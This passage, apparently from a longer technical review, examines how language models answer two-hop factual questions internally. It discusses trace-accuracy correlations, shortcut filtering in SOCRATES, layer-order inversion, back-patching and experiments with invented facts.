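The restriction also removes whole tasks, because Khandelwal and Pavlick leave out any task with fewer than ten usable right answers. An average over so few questions would mean little. For Llama 3 3B, this excludes six tasks: the birth year of a song's artist, the founding year and the founder of a person's university, the remainder task, the reversed words and the rotated colours. The model gave fewer than ten usable right answers on each of the two university tasks, even though each has almost 5,000 questions.

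That leaves 12 tasks. The excluded ones include some where the model does very badly, so the remaining tasks probably cover a narrower range of accuracy, which usually weakens a correlation. But it's hard to say how the missing tasks would have changed r². Including the university tasks would have strengthened a positive correlation if the model fails on them because it never identifies the university, but weakened it if the model identifies the university and then can't recall the founder.

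The averages for the remaining tasks may also be imprecise. A task with only ten right answers counts as much as one with hundreds. If half of a task's questions score near 1 and half near 0, an average over ten of them has a standard error of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such random error tends to pull a correlation towards zero.

Comparing tasks of different kinds can also distort the correlation. Of the 12 tasks, the three antonym tasks and the three arithmetic tasks have two valid intermediate answers, which gives them an advantage on the internal score over the six chains of facts. If the model is also better at arithmetic and translation than at recalling facts, the difference between task types would produce a positive correlation by itself, and if the model is worse at them, the difference would hide one.

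### How much twelve tasks can show

With only 12 tasks, a correlation can be quite far from its true value by chance. If the trace and accuracy were unrelated, about 5% of random sets of 12 tasks would still have an r² above 0.33. An r² of 0.22 is therefore too low to rule out that the two are unrelated.

To get a range of plausible values, statisticians usually transform r so that its error is roughly the same size whatever the true correlation is. The transformed value is z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), and its standard error is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of points. For Llama 3 3B, assuming the correlation is positive:

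- r = √0.22 ≈ 0.47, so z ≈ 0.51.
- The standard error is 1/√9 ≈ 0.33.
- The 95% interval for z is 0.51 ± 1.96 × 0.33, or about −0.14 to 1.16.
- Converting back gives a range for r of about −0.14 to 0.82.

If the correlation is negative, the range is −0.82 to 0.14 instead. Either way, the true r² could be anything from 0 to about 0.68. The trace could therefore be useless for predicting which tasks a model does well on, or it could account for as much as two-thirds of the differences in accuracy between them. The study did not find a strong correlation, but it had too few tasks to rule one out.

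The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent, and they clearly aren't. The three antonym tasks use the same words and the same first step, and differ only in the language of the answer. Both product tasks go through the company. The book and film tasks both lead to a person's birth year, and the landmark and park tasks both lead to a capital. It's hard to say how many independent tasks the 12 are equivalent to. If it were six, the interval would run from −0.55 to 0.93, which is too wide to rule out much.

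For the same model, the internal score has an r² of 0.65 with a measure of how the task is laid out in the model's input and output vectors. The same calculation puts the true value between about 0.19 and 0.89. The score therefore reflects something that differs systematically between tasks, and noise alone is a poor explanation for its weaker correlation with accuracy. But this interval overlaps a good deal with the one for accuracy, so the difference between 0.65 and the 0.22 for accuracy isn't certain.

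The other four models provide some evidence that the result for Llama 3 3B isn't peculiar to that model, because two of them come from a different developer and give values in the same general range. The average r² over the five models is 0.21 and the median is 0.14.

The correlations for all five models come from the same set of tasks, so they don't amount to five separate experiments. A task that is unusually hard for some unrelated reason can affect every correlation in the same way. For example, exact matching penalises a reasonable but unexpected antonym whichever model produces it. Also, Llama 3 3B Instruct is Llama 3 3B with further training, so those two are likely to have much in common.

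If the five results were independent, with 12 tasks for each model and a positive correlation in all five, the combined estimate for r would be about 0.45, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.65. That would be good evidence for a real but moderate relation. But the models share their tasks, so the true uncertainty is larger, and probably closer to that of a single model than this calculation suggests. Reducing it would require more tasks, because adding more models to the same 18 wouldn't help much.

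The same reasoning applies to OLMo 2 13B, whose r of 0.67 across 12 tasks has an interval from 0.16 to 0.90, again assuming a positive sign. The interval excludes zero, unlike that for Llama 3 3B. If there were no relation, a correlation this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But it is the largest of five, and the chance of at least one of five models reaching this level could be as high as 9%. The interval also overlaps with those of all the other models. It is quite possible that the true correlation is the same in all five, around 0.4 or 0.5, and that one estimate came out high and another low.

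### Comparing right and wrong answers

Correlations across tasks can't show whether the trace matters for individual questions. An alternative is to compare questions the model got right with questions it got wrong, as Khandelwal and Pavlick did for Llama 3 3B. They used only questions for which the model knew each individual step, combined them across all the tasks, and plotted how visible the intermediate answer was at each layer. The intermediate answer had a clear peak after the input and before the final answer when the model was right, but a much less clear one when it was wrong.

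The researchers concluded that this difference between correct and wrong answers doesn't hold in general and is more likely due to imbalances in the data. When they looked at wrong answers one task at a time, the intermediate answer was often clearly visible there too. The difference is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the model succeeds when it represents the intermediate answer and fails when it doesn't.

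Such a difference can arise when tasks contribute unequal numbers of questions to the two groups. In an invented example with four tasks, right and wrong answers have the same average score within each task, so the trace has no bearing on whether the model is right.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Average score, right | Average score, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 1,500 | 500 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
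| Task B | 500 | 1,500 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Task C | 300 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Task D | 100 | 300 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All combined | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

When answers from all four tasks are pooled, the right ones have a much stronger trace than the wrong ones, because most of the right answers come from task A, where the trace is always strong, and most of the wrong ones come from task B, where it is always weak. The task-level correlation between trace strength and accuracy is exactly zero, because one of the two tasks with 75% accuracy has a strong trace and the other a weak one, and the same is true of the two tasks with 25% accuracy. The pooled comparison still shows a large difference because tasks A and B have five times as many questions as C and D.

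This is a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data is absent or reversed within each group. Combining the tasks could also hide a real difference within each of them if the model did very well on a task where the intermediate answer was hard to decode.

The real tasks are similarly unequal in size. Each of the three antonym tasks has 2,398 questions, while the park task has only 743. A question enters the comparison only if the model answers all the individual steps correctly, and how often it does so also varies between tasks. Khandelwal and Pavlick's explanation is therefore plausible, and the combined comparison can't settle the sign of the correlation across tasks, although it might seem to point to a positive one.

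However, the intermediate answer can be visible in many of the cases a model gets wrong and still be visible more often in those it gets right. Suppose that in some task it ranks in the top two for 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. A plot of the wrong answers would show it clearly, but the model would still be more likely to be right when it ranks that high. The plots for single tasks show that the intermediate answer can be present when the model fails, which is enough to reject the simple explanation that the failures come from a missing first hop. They are weaker evidence that the strength of the intermediate answer is unrelated to accuracy within a task.

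A better test would compare right and wrong answers within each task and then average the differences, so that a task with many right answers can't dominate the group of right answers. It would also account for how well known the subject is. A model's training data probably contains more about famous films than obscure ones, which may make the director easier to decode and the director's birth year easier to recall, even if the model doesn't use the director to find the birth year.

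### What the averages hide

Most questions score either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so a task's average score gives the misleading impression that the intermediate answer is present to a similar degree across the task. The share of questions in these two ranges is 82% for Llama 3 3B, 81% for its instruct version, 79% for Llama 3 8B, 85% for OLMo 2 7B and 77% for OLMo 2 13B.

An average of 0.5 can therefore arise in different ways. If the intermediate answer ranks second for every question, the model processes all the questions in much the same way. If it ranks first for half of them and far from the top for the rest, no question scores near the average, and the model seems to process the two halves differently.

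In Khandelwal and Pavlick's data, the average score is a fair description of individual questions for some tasks but not for others. It is for Spanish antonyms, where nearly every question shows a clear intermediate answer, and for the birth years of film directors, where almost none does. When Llama 3 3B has to add 100 and double the result, the scores are spread more evenly over the scale, so the average is a poor guide to how the model handled any one number.

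These distributions also include only questions the model got right, and tasks with more right answers carry more weight. The 82% therefore doesn't estimate how a typical task behaves or show how failures would divide between high and low scores. If nearly all failures on a task had low scores and its right answers were evenly split, a researcher who saw only the right answers would miss a strong link with accuracy. For the task of adding 100 and doubling, which has a reasonable number of both high and low scores, a researcher could compare how often the model is right in each group. For film directors, hardly any right answers have a high score to allow that comparison, and the model finds the birth year without the director's name becoming visible.

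## Right answers without a detectable intermediate answer

Llama 3 3B can answer a two-hop question correctly with or without a detectable intermediate answer, f(x), which is one reason accuracy doesn't reliably indicate whether f(x) is detectable. When the model has to give the Spanish antonym of an English word, the English antonym usually becomes detectable before the Spanish one. But when it has to give the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never becomes detectable before the year. For *Cape Fear*, the director is Martin Scorsese and the year is 1942. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the difference, because Khandelwal and Pavlick compared only questions where the model knew both facts.

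The form of a task is a poor guide to how clearly an intermediate answer will show up. For example, when a model adds 10 or 100 to a number and then doubles the result, how clearly the intermediate number shows up depends on whether it adds 10 or 100.

Khandelwal and Pavlick use "direct" or "idiomatic" to describe processing with no detectable intermediate answer. The label is provisional, since the model may represent Scorsese in a form that the lens misses. But in some tasks the lens detects no intermediate answer for nearly all questions, and they looked for an explanation in the geometry of the model's vectors.

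### Tasks as translations

The idea comes from older models that gave each word a single vector. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that in such models the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is about the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman". Adding one fixed vector to the vector for a male word therefore gives roughly the vector for its female counterpart. This is a translation in the geometric sense. Transformers seem well suited to it because each layer adds an update to the residual stream. Khandelwal and Pavlick hypothesize that some two-hop tasks work this way, so that a model can get from x to the answer without computing f(x).

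They tested each task in four steps:

1. They represented the input by the average of its tokens' input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. For *Cape Fear*, that is the average of the vectors for the tokens in the title.
2. They represented the answer by the row of the output layer's matrix for the answer's first token.
3. On 100 examples, they used least squares to find the one vector t that brings the inputs closest to the answers when added to them. This is just the average difference between the answer vectors and the input vectors.
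4. On the remaining examples, they added t to the input and measured the cosine similarity between the result and the true answer's vector. It is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers each, and the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1) had the answers (4, 3) and (5, 2). The difference is (3, 1) both times, so t = (3, 1). Adding t to a new input (0, 3) gives (3, 4). If the true answer's vector is also (3, 4), the similarity is 1, a perfect fit. If it is (4, −3), the similarity is 0.

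For Llama 3 3B, the better a translation fits a task, the weaker the trace of the intermediate answer (r² = 0.65 across tasks). The table shows the results for all five models, both for translations and for linear maps, which are more flexible.

| Model | r², translation fit and trace | r², linear fit and trace | r², translation fit and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
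| Llama 3 3B Instruct | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

The geometry therefore predicts fairly well whether a trace appears, but very poorly whether the model answers correctly. If a good translation fit does indicate the direct route, tasks that take this route are about as hard for the model as the others.

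The simpler translation gives the stronger correlation, perhaps because a hundred examples are too few to fit a linear map. A linear map can rotate and stretch vectors as well as shift them, but Llama 3 3B's vectors have 3,072 numbers each, so a linear map between two such spaces has over 9 million adjustable values.

Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that training turns some functions into primitives, which the model represents well enough to compute in one step, and that the model composes functions only when it has no such primitive. On this view, "the birth year of a film's director" could be a single function for the model, even though a person would split it into two.

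The fit may mostly reflect how narrow the range of answers is. Because t is the average answer minus the average input, the predicted vector for *Cape Fear* equals the average answer vector plus the difference between this title's vector and the average title vector. If all the answers have similar vectors, the prediction will be close to the right answer for any film. This is likely for birth years, because Llama 3 splits numbers into chunks of up to three digits. The first token of 1942 is "194", and a dozen or so such tokens cover the birth years of nearly all film directors. It is also hard to see how the average of the vectors for "Cape" and "Fear" could point to 1942 in particular. Comparing each prediction with wrong answers of the same kind, such as other years, would settle whether the narrow range explains the fit.

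Khandelwal and Pavlick's results for the separate hops are at least consistent with that explanation. How well a translation fits the first hop, from film to director, is almost unrelated to the trace (r² = 0.02), while the fit for the second hop, from director to year, is more closely related to it (r² = 0.51). The second hop has the same answers as the whole task, so a narrow range of answers would improve the fit of both.

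The correlation also depends on the readout. When Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the trace in Llama 3 3B with a Patchscope instead of the logit lens, r² fell from 0.65 to 0.30. If this comparison uses the same 12 tasks, chance alone would produce an r² of at least 0.30 about 7% of the time. They suggest that the logit lens may be better at finding these intermediate answers. But the logit lens and the translation test both use the output layer's matrix, so part of the 0.65 may come from that shared matrix. The lower figure is probably the safer estimate of how well geometry predicts the model's route, rather than what one readout can find.

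### Composing without a readable trace

A model may also compose without leaving a trace that researchers can find. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) investigated this by asking how much a model has to store. They trained small transformers (250,000 to 15 million parameters) on questions about invented people, such as who someone's mother's boss is. Each person had 17 randomly chosen relations to other people.

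For 1,000 people with 17 relations each, identifying one person takes about 10 bits, so storing every relation once takes 1,000 × 17 × 10 = 170,000 bits. A model that memorises the answer to every two-hop question separately has to store 17 times as much, about 2.9 million bits. A transformer that composes needs 340,000 bits, because it has to store each fact twice, in the earlier layers for the first hop and in the later layers for the second. Earlier work had found that transformers can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the size a model needs to answer the questions is a clue to whether it memorises or composes.

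Johnston and colleagues found that their measurements best fit the hypothesis that the models store each fact twice, which also fit which new questions the models could answer. Yet the probes they trained to recover the intermediate person from the models' vectors failed. The researchers don't regard the storage evidence as conclusive, since they covered a limited range of sizes and measured only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts. Even so, their results are a reason not to conclude that Llama 3 3B skips the director just because his name isn't detected.

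Some of their models did skip the intermediate person. With suitably chosen data, very small models got stuck memorising each two-hop answer separately, although they would have done better by composing the two hops.

### Shortcuts in the training data

Large models could memorise answers in a similar way when the training text links the two ends of a chain, such as *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and 1971.

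*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that editing a single fact in a model often fails to change the multi-hop answers that depend on it, because some neurons link the first entity directly to the last. If someone edited the model to name a different author for the book, it might still answer 1971.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* introduced SOCRATES, a set of questions designed to exclude such cases. One of its examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, and the United States hosted the Summer Olympics that year. But Johansson is American, and many texts mention her with the United States, so a model could answer correctly without knowing anything about the Olympics. It could also ignore Johansson and guess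 the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

To prevent the first kind of shortcut, the researchers started with pairs of facts from Wikidata that are well known separately but few texts would combine. They left out chains whose ends have some other obvious connection, such as Johansson's own country of birth, and names that give the answer away, such as the University of Washington. They then searched 4.8 billion documents from six public collections of training text and dropped every question whose starting entity and answer appeared in the same document. This left 7,232 of the roughly 100,000 questions.

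To catch guesses, they also gave each model the question with the specific information removed, for example asking about the year "the person" was born. If a model still gave the right answer, they left that question out of its score. They also discarded replies in which the model wrote out the intermediate answer or listed several candidates.

The same search covered Compositional Celebrities, the dataset of Press and colleagues, who introduced the compositionality gap. The person and the answer appeared together in at least one document for 85% of its questions, and for 100% of those about the capital of a celebrity's country. A right answer on this dataset is therefore weak evidence of composition. The share of questions that models answered by a shortcut could still be lower than 85%, because a single document among billions may be too little for a model to learn the association.

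To estimate how much shortcuts help, the researchers built a second set with almost the same mix of question types but without the filters. The models' success rate on SOCRATES was about a third of their rate on this second set. Obscurity may explain some of the difference, because a person who never appears in the same document as the answer is probably less well known, and a model may recall facts about obscure people less reliably even when it gets them right once.

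The best models of 2024 did badly on SOCRATES overall. When they knew both facts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined them correctly on 8.4% of questions and GPT-4o on 7.6%, while GPT-4o reached 92.8% when it wrote out its reasoning. These averages mostly reflect questions whose intermediate answer is a year, which make up 96% of the dataset. The models did far worse on these than on questions whose intermediate answer is a country, but the dataset has only 166 country questions. The filter removed most of the others because people and universities often appear in the same texts as facts about their countries. Newer models did much better on Greenblatt's test, but it used different two-hop questions, so it doesn't show how they would do on SOCRATES.

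Shortcuts inflate the success rate, but they don't account for all of it. The researchers confirmed this with OLMo 7B, a predecessor of the OLMo 2 models, whose full training text is public in its original order. They looked for questions where the starting entity and the answer never occurred together in any training sequence. For 110 of these questions, the model knew both facts at some point in training and probably wasn't guessing. It answered 13 of the 110 correctly at some point. In 12 of the 13, it learned the single facts before the composed answer, as one would expect if it was combining them.

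### When models learn to combine facts

Researchers can never be quite sure what a model has read about the real world, so Balesni and colleagues taught models facts about invented people, for instance that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They wrote 693 such pairs of facts and trained the models on each fact in 30 wordings. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question (where was Russ's spouse born?) and its answer, to show the models the task. They then tested the models on the two-hop questions for the other 243 pairs.

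The models learned the single facts almost perfectly and could combine them when they wrote out the steps. They failed to combine them without written steps, and the two open models gave the right answers no more probability than answers shuffled at random.

Balesni and colleagues then tried to train Llama 3 8B to make the intermediate answer detectable. When a question mentioned Russ's spouse, they rewarded the model for making Hay visible to the logit lens at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training pairs but not for the test pairs, and its two-hop answers didn't improve.

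Putting both facts in the same document, either in the training data or in the prompt, did help. For training documents, Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model learned to predict Showing from Russ, the kind of shortcut that SOCRATES excludes. Using a real fact for the second hop also helped, as in the earlier question about who created Kevin's favourite programming language, Python. Llama 3 8B answered about 20% of these questions correctly across 63 types. It had the second fact for only about 65% of them, so it correctly answered roughly a third of the questions for which it had both facts.

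Why should a real second fact make such a difference? Balesni and colleagues found the result surprising and left it unexplained, but the small transformers of Zhang and colleagues suggest an answer. These models learned all the single facts but saw only some of them inside two-hop combinations. Whether they could then answer a new combination depended on the second fact:

| First fact appeared in training combinations | Second fact appeared in training combinations | Result on new combinations |
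|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Success |
| No | Yes | Some success, after longer training |
| Yes | No | Failure |
| No | No | Failure |

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the upper layers learn. When a model learns a fact in isolation, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it to the output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the intermediate answer and the upper layers must look up the second fact, which they can do only for facts they were trained to look up. To test this explanation, the researchers made the model use the same four layers twice, so that a fact learned for the first pass was available for the second. The model then succeeded on all four kinds of combination.

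Python is a real language, and the web has plenty of text that refers to its features or its creator indirectly. Llama 3 8B may therefore have practised using facts about Python as a second step, while it had no such practice with Hay's birthplace. Balesni and colleagues' invented pairs correspond to the last row of the table and their mixed pairs to the second. (The first fact may matter more than the table suggests. Johnston and colleagues' models also seemed to need the first fact to have appeared as a first hop in training.)

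A newer experiment, reported in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, used more facts and stated them in ordinary English. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For half of the people, the training text also contained statements that combined two facts, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". The other half appeared only in separate biographies, and their friends and enemies also came from that half.

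The researchers tried nine ways of writing the additional text. They then trained each model further on questions about three-quarters of the exposed people and tested it on the rest. The best version answered 76% of the two-hop questions about exposed people correctly. For the unexposed half, every version scored 1–2%, which is chance level. The best version still answered 82% of the single-fact questions about these people correctly, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the low scores. A second set of models, with a design based on Llama, showed the same difference between exposed and unexposed people.

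Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure to combined facts during pretraining is necessary for latent composition. They also suggest that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general skill of composing facts. The results fit that suggestion well. The people in the test had also appeared in the combined statements, so a model could answer by remembering where Marcus Halloway's friend was born, without identifying the friend. When the additional text always named the friend ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"), the score stayed at 2%. No version could answer three-hop questions. The 76% score may therefore largely reflect direct recall.

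The claim that exposure is necessary needs a qualification, though. Llama 3 8B could answer some questions about Balesni and colleagues' invented people, who never appeared in a combined statement either. Karmim and colleagues kept the two halves apart, so for an unexposed person, neither fact had been used in composition before. Their experiment therefore can't show which fact needs the exposure, but the other studies suggest it is the second.

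If the same holds for models trained on the web, composition develops fact by fact. It would come early for facts that many texts use as a second step, such as those about countries, and late or never for the rest. This would help explain why models from 2024 did so much better on SOCRATES when the intermediate answer was a country. The dataset's creators offer a similar guess. If composition does develop this way, a model might compose the answer to one question and recall the answer to the next, even within a single task.

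### Final answers that appear first

With longer chains, the final answer sometimes becomes readable before the first intermediate one. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They used the entity-description Patchscope on MQuAKE questions where the model got every single hop and the full question right. For each question, they recorded the earliest layer at which the first intermediate answer appeared at the last token of the subject, the entity the chain starts from. They compared this with the earliest layer at which the final answer appeared at the last token of the whole question. For Llama 3 8B, the results were:

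| Hops | First intermediate answer, average layer | Final answer, average layer | Share of questions where the final answer appears first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

Under the hop-aligned circuit hypothesis, the final answer should always come after the intermediate ones. Liu and colleagues report no inversion on two-hop questions because the answers come in the expected order on average. But in the questions where they could decode both answers, the final answer came first 37% of the time.

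The average for four-hop questions depends partly on which descriptions are included. When Liu and colleagues removed those least related to the question, the gap of 1.4 layers shrank to 0.8 with one filter and 0.2 with another. GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, showed no inversion in its four-hop averages, with the first intermediate answer at layer 5.4 and the final answer at 9.5.

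The measurement also favours early readings, because one match is enough to set the earliest layer and the first few layers are the most prone to chance matches. The last token comes after the whole question, so if the question asks for a continent or an official language, the model may already represent some likely candidates there, whatever the subject is. Removing the subject from the question, as the SOCRATES researchers did to catch guesses, would show how often the right answer still appears.

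Liu and colleagues propose a different picture, which they call probabilistic recall-and-extract. The feed-forward blocks in the early layers bring up many pieces of related knowledge at once, including facts from later hops, and attention in the deeper layers then picks out the answer. They describe the result as a mixture of routes:

P(answer) ≈ P(hop by hop) × P(answer | hop by hop) + P(direct) × P(answer | direct) + other routes

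Here P(hop by hop) is the probability that the model follows the chain, and P(answer | hop by hop) is the probability that it then gives the right answer. The direct terms are defined the same way.

This account is consistent with both of Khandelwal and Pavlick's patterns, and it explains how a shortcut can work alongside real composition. It is also hard to refute, because a mixture with the right weights can produce almost any order of appearance. The hop-by-hop hypothesis is easier to refute because it makes a definite prediction.

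The evidence that the early final answer matters comes mostly from GPT-J, whereas the inversion appears in Llama 3 8B's averages. When Liu and colleagues disturbed the early layers at the end of the question, this harmed GPT-J's answers more than disturbing the subject did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, disturbing the end of the question had a much weaker effect than disturbing the subject, so the early signal had less influence there.

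The results count against the strict claim that a model must resolve every intermediate answer, in order, before it can represent the final one, but they don't show that models usually skip the intermediate steps. A final answer detected early may be one guess among many, which the model confirms only after working through the hops. On two-hop questions, the intermediate answer still appeared first more often than the final answer did.

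## Wrong answers despite a detectable intermediate answer

A model can also identify John Boyne and still get his birth year wrong. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked at wrong answers for each task separately and often found a clearly visible intermediate answer. Such cases weaken the correlation between trace and accuracy, just as right answers without a trace do. They are less puzzling, though, because a model can complete the first hop by identifying Boyne and then fail to recall when he was born.

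### Hopping too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried to find the point where models fail on such questions. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and tested six open models from 2023 and 2024. They dropped a question if a model still answered it correctly without the song or the word "performer", because the model was probably using a shortcut.

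For each model, they compared questions it answered correctly with questions it got wrong although it could recall both facts. They applied the entity-description Patchscope at the end of the song's title to look for John Lennon, and at the end of the question to look for Yoko Ono. The table shows how often they found each.

| Model | Intermediate answer, right answers | Intermediate answer, wrong answers | Final answer, right answers | Final answer, wrong answers |
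|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 73% | 47% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 71% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 74% | 40% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 86% | 50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 80% | 65% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 77% | 52% |

On average, the intermediate answer is decodable only 5 percentage points less often when the model is wrong. The largest difference is 15 points, for Llama 2 7B, and even there the r² between decodability and correctness across individual questions is only about 0.02. The final answer is decodable 29 points less often when the model is wrong, but part of that gap is unavoidable, because a model that outputs "Yoko Ono" must represent her at the last position by the last layer.

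The Patchscope may hide some of the difference between the two groups in the first hop, because it can carry out a hop itself. The models could name the performer of "Imagine" in both groups, so the Patchscope could produce Lennon's name even where the model had not identified him while answering.

Biran and colleagues attribute the failures to timing. In their account, the early layers identify Lennon at the position of the song's title, the middle layers move this information to the end of the question, and the upper layers retrieve his spouse there. If the information arrives late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his spouse, even though the model can recall it when the question names Lennon.

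Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, fits this account well. When the model answers correctly, Lennon first appears at layer 8.9 on average, and important information starts to reach the last position at layer 10.2. When it answers incorrectly, that information starts to move at layer 7.5, before Lennon first appears at layer 11.9.

The other models fit this pattern less well. The intermediate answer appears later in wrong answers than in correct ones for four of the six models, in one case by only 0.2 layers, and slightly earlier for the other two. The test for the movement of information also had to be looser for wrong answers. Blocking the information had to make a correct answer wrong, whereas any change in the output counted if the answer was already wrong. This could make the movement seem to start earlier in wrong answers.

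### Back-patching

If a model fails because it runs out of suitable layers, giving it more layers should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method they call back-patching:

1. They run the model on the question and save the vector at one position from a later layer, say layer 20.
2. They run the same question again and put the saved vector into the same position at an earlier layer, say layer 8.
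3. The layers from there on process the vector again, and the model gives a new answer.

The saved vector comes from the same question, so it adds no outside information. The only change is that the model's early layers run again, this time on a vector that may already represent Lennon.

Back-patching corrected 32–66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and on whether the researchers moved the vector at the end of the title or at the end of the question. At the end of the question, back-patching worked best when they moved a vector from the upper layers to the lower ones, as their account predicts.

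These figures count a question as corrected if any pair of layers gives the right answer. A model with 32 layers has about 500 pairs, and one with 80 layers has over 3,000. If each of 500 pairs had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would do so for 39% of the questions. Luck probably explains much less than that, because similar pairs give similar results. Counting how often the same search produces one particular wrong answer would help estimate the role of luck. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, because only some pairs work and one would have to know in advance which ones.

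### Stopping at the intermediate answer

A model can also fail by giving the intermediate answer even though it has the second fact. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, found this with questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the right answer is Leopold and the intermediate answer is Maria. They compared three candidate answers on 568 questions in which all three entities are people. Llama 2 7B ranked the right answer highest in 52.3% of cases, the intermediate answer in 42.4%, and the first person's spouse (here Mozart's wife Constanze) in 5.3%.

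So in about nine out of ten wrong answers, the model found the intermediate answer and gave it as the final answer. Any readout that ranks tokens would show a very strong trace of the intermediate answer here. The small models mentioned earlier made the same mistake when they answered "Denmark" to a question about the capital of Hamlet's country.

To find out why, the researchers measured how much each neuron in the model contributes to an answer:

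importance = log P(answer | h + v) − log P(answer | h)

Here h is the vector before the neuron's contribution, v is the contribution, and P is the probability computed with the logit lens. If a neuron raises the probability of "Leopold" from 2% to 4%, its importance is log 2, or about 0.69. The researchers also traced which earlier neurons activate the important ones, and called the whole method logit flow.

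They found that Llama 2 7B recalls a single fact in two steps. Layers 7–20 retrieve information related to the name, which for Mozart includes both Maria and Leopold. Layers 20–31 combine it with the relation, such as "mother", to select one person. In a two-hop question, the model therefore represents Maria only in the upper layers, at the word "mother". When it gets the answer wrong, the last position draws heavily on that representation at around layer 28. The few remaining layers raise the probability of Leopold, but raise Maria's more.

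Yu and colleagues say this partly agrees with the "hopping too late" account. The second hop starts late, but the upper layers still hold some of the information it needs. If that is right, the model's knowledge of the second fact somewhat affects the probabilities even when the answer is wrong.

Their repair, back attention, resembles back-patching, except that the model learns which vectors to bring back. After the model processes the question once, an early layer gets an additional attention step that can use vectors from higher layers. The researchers added this step to layer 6 of four models and trained it. On the questions from *Hopping Too Late*, accuracy rose from 11.5% to 47.8% for Llama 3 8B, and from 6.5–8.8% to 37.0–42.7% for the other three. In the Mozart example, the trained component drew mainly on the vectors at "mother" from layers 27 to 30, as the explanation predicts. But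 the original models used for comparison had no additional training, so some of the improvement may come from the training.

### Practised and isolated facts

With a pretrained model, it's hard to tell whether the second fact is missing from the upper layers or present but too weak. Researchers can control this by training small models on invented facts. Much of this work uses a design from *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), with 2,000 entities and 200 relations, all meaningless symbols. Each entity has 20 randomly chosen facts, for a total of 40,000.

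The model learns all 40,000 facts individually. For 95% of them, the training data also includes two-hop questions that combine them. This report calls these "practised facts" and the other 5%, which appear only individually, "isolated facts".

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on this data. After about 14,000 training steps, it answered over 99% of the training questions correctly, but at most 9.2% of new questions that combined practised facts. It came close to 100% on these only after about 50 times as many steps, a kind of late improvement known as grokking. On questions that combined two isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

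Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, added questions that mix the two kinds of fact. They found three phases of learning:

1. The model memorises the training data but answers few new two-hop questions.
2. It learns to answer new questions that combine two practised facts.
3. It learns to answer questions in which an isolated fact comes first and a practised fact second.

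The model never learned to use a fact as the second hop if it had seen that fact only in isolation or practised it only as a first hop. When the researchers removed certain facts from the second position in all training questions, the model failed on new questions that needed them there, although it still used them correctly in the first position. Facts that appeared more often as a second hop in training became usable there sooner.

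### Readable before it is usable

The phases let researchers check whether the intermediate answer becomes decodable when the model learns to compose. Ye and colleagues first had to find where the model represents this answer in a usable form, which they did with a version of activation patching.

Suppose one question asks for the employer of Ann's mother, Beth, and another asks for the birthplace of Carl's boss. The researchers replace the vector at "boss" in the second question with the vector at "mother" from the first. If the copied vector represents Beth in a usable form, the model should now name Beth's birthplace, which answers neither original question. If the first question is g(f(x)) and the second is g′(f′(x′)), the expected output is g′(f(x)). Only this exact answer counts as a success. Ordinary activation patching often checks only whether the answer changes, but a damaged vector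 could also change the answer.

The copied vector worked best in the middle layers, and the researchers used layer 5 for their other tests. But in phase 1, it hardly ever worked at any layer.

They then tried to decode the intermediate answer from the layer 5 vector in two ways. The direct readout used the logit lens. For the full-run readout, they put the vector into another, randomly chosen question, let the remaining layers process it, and decoded the result. The table shows how often each readout found the intermediate answer.

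| First fact | Readout | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Direct | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Isolated | Direct | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |
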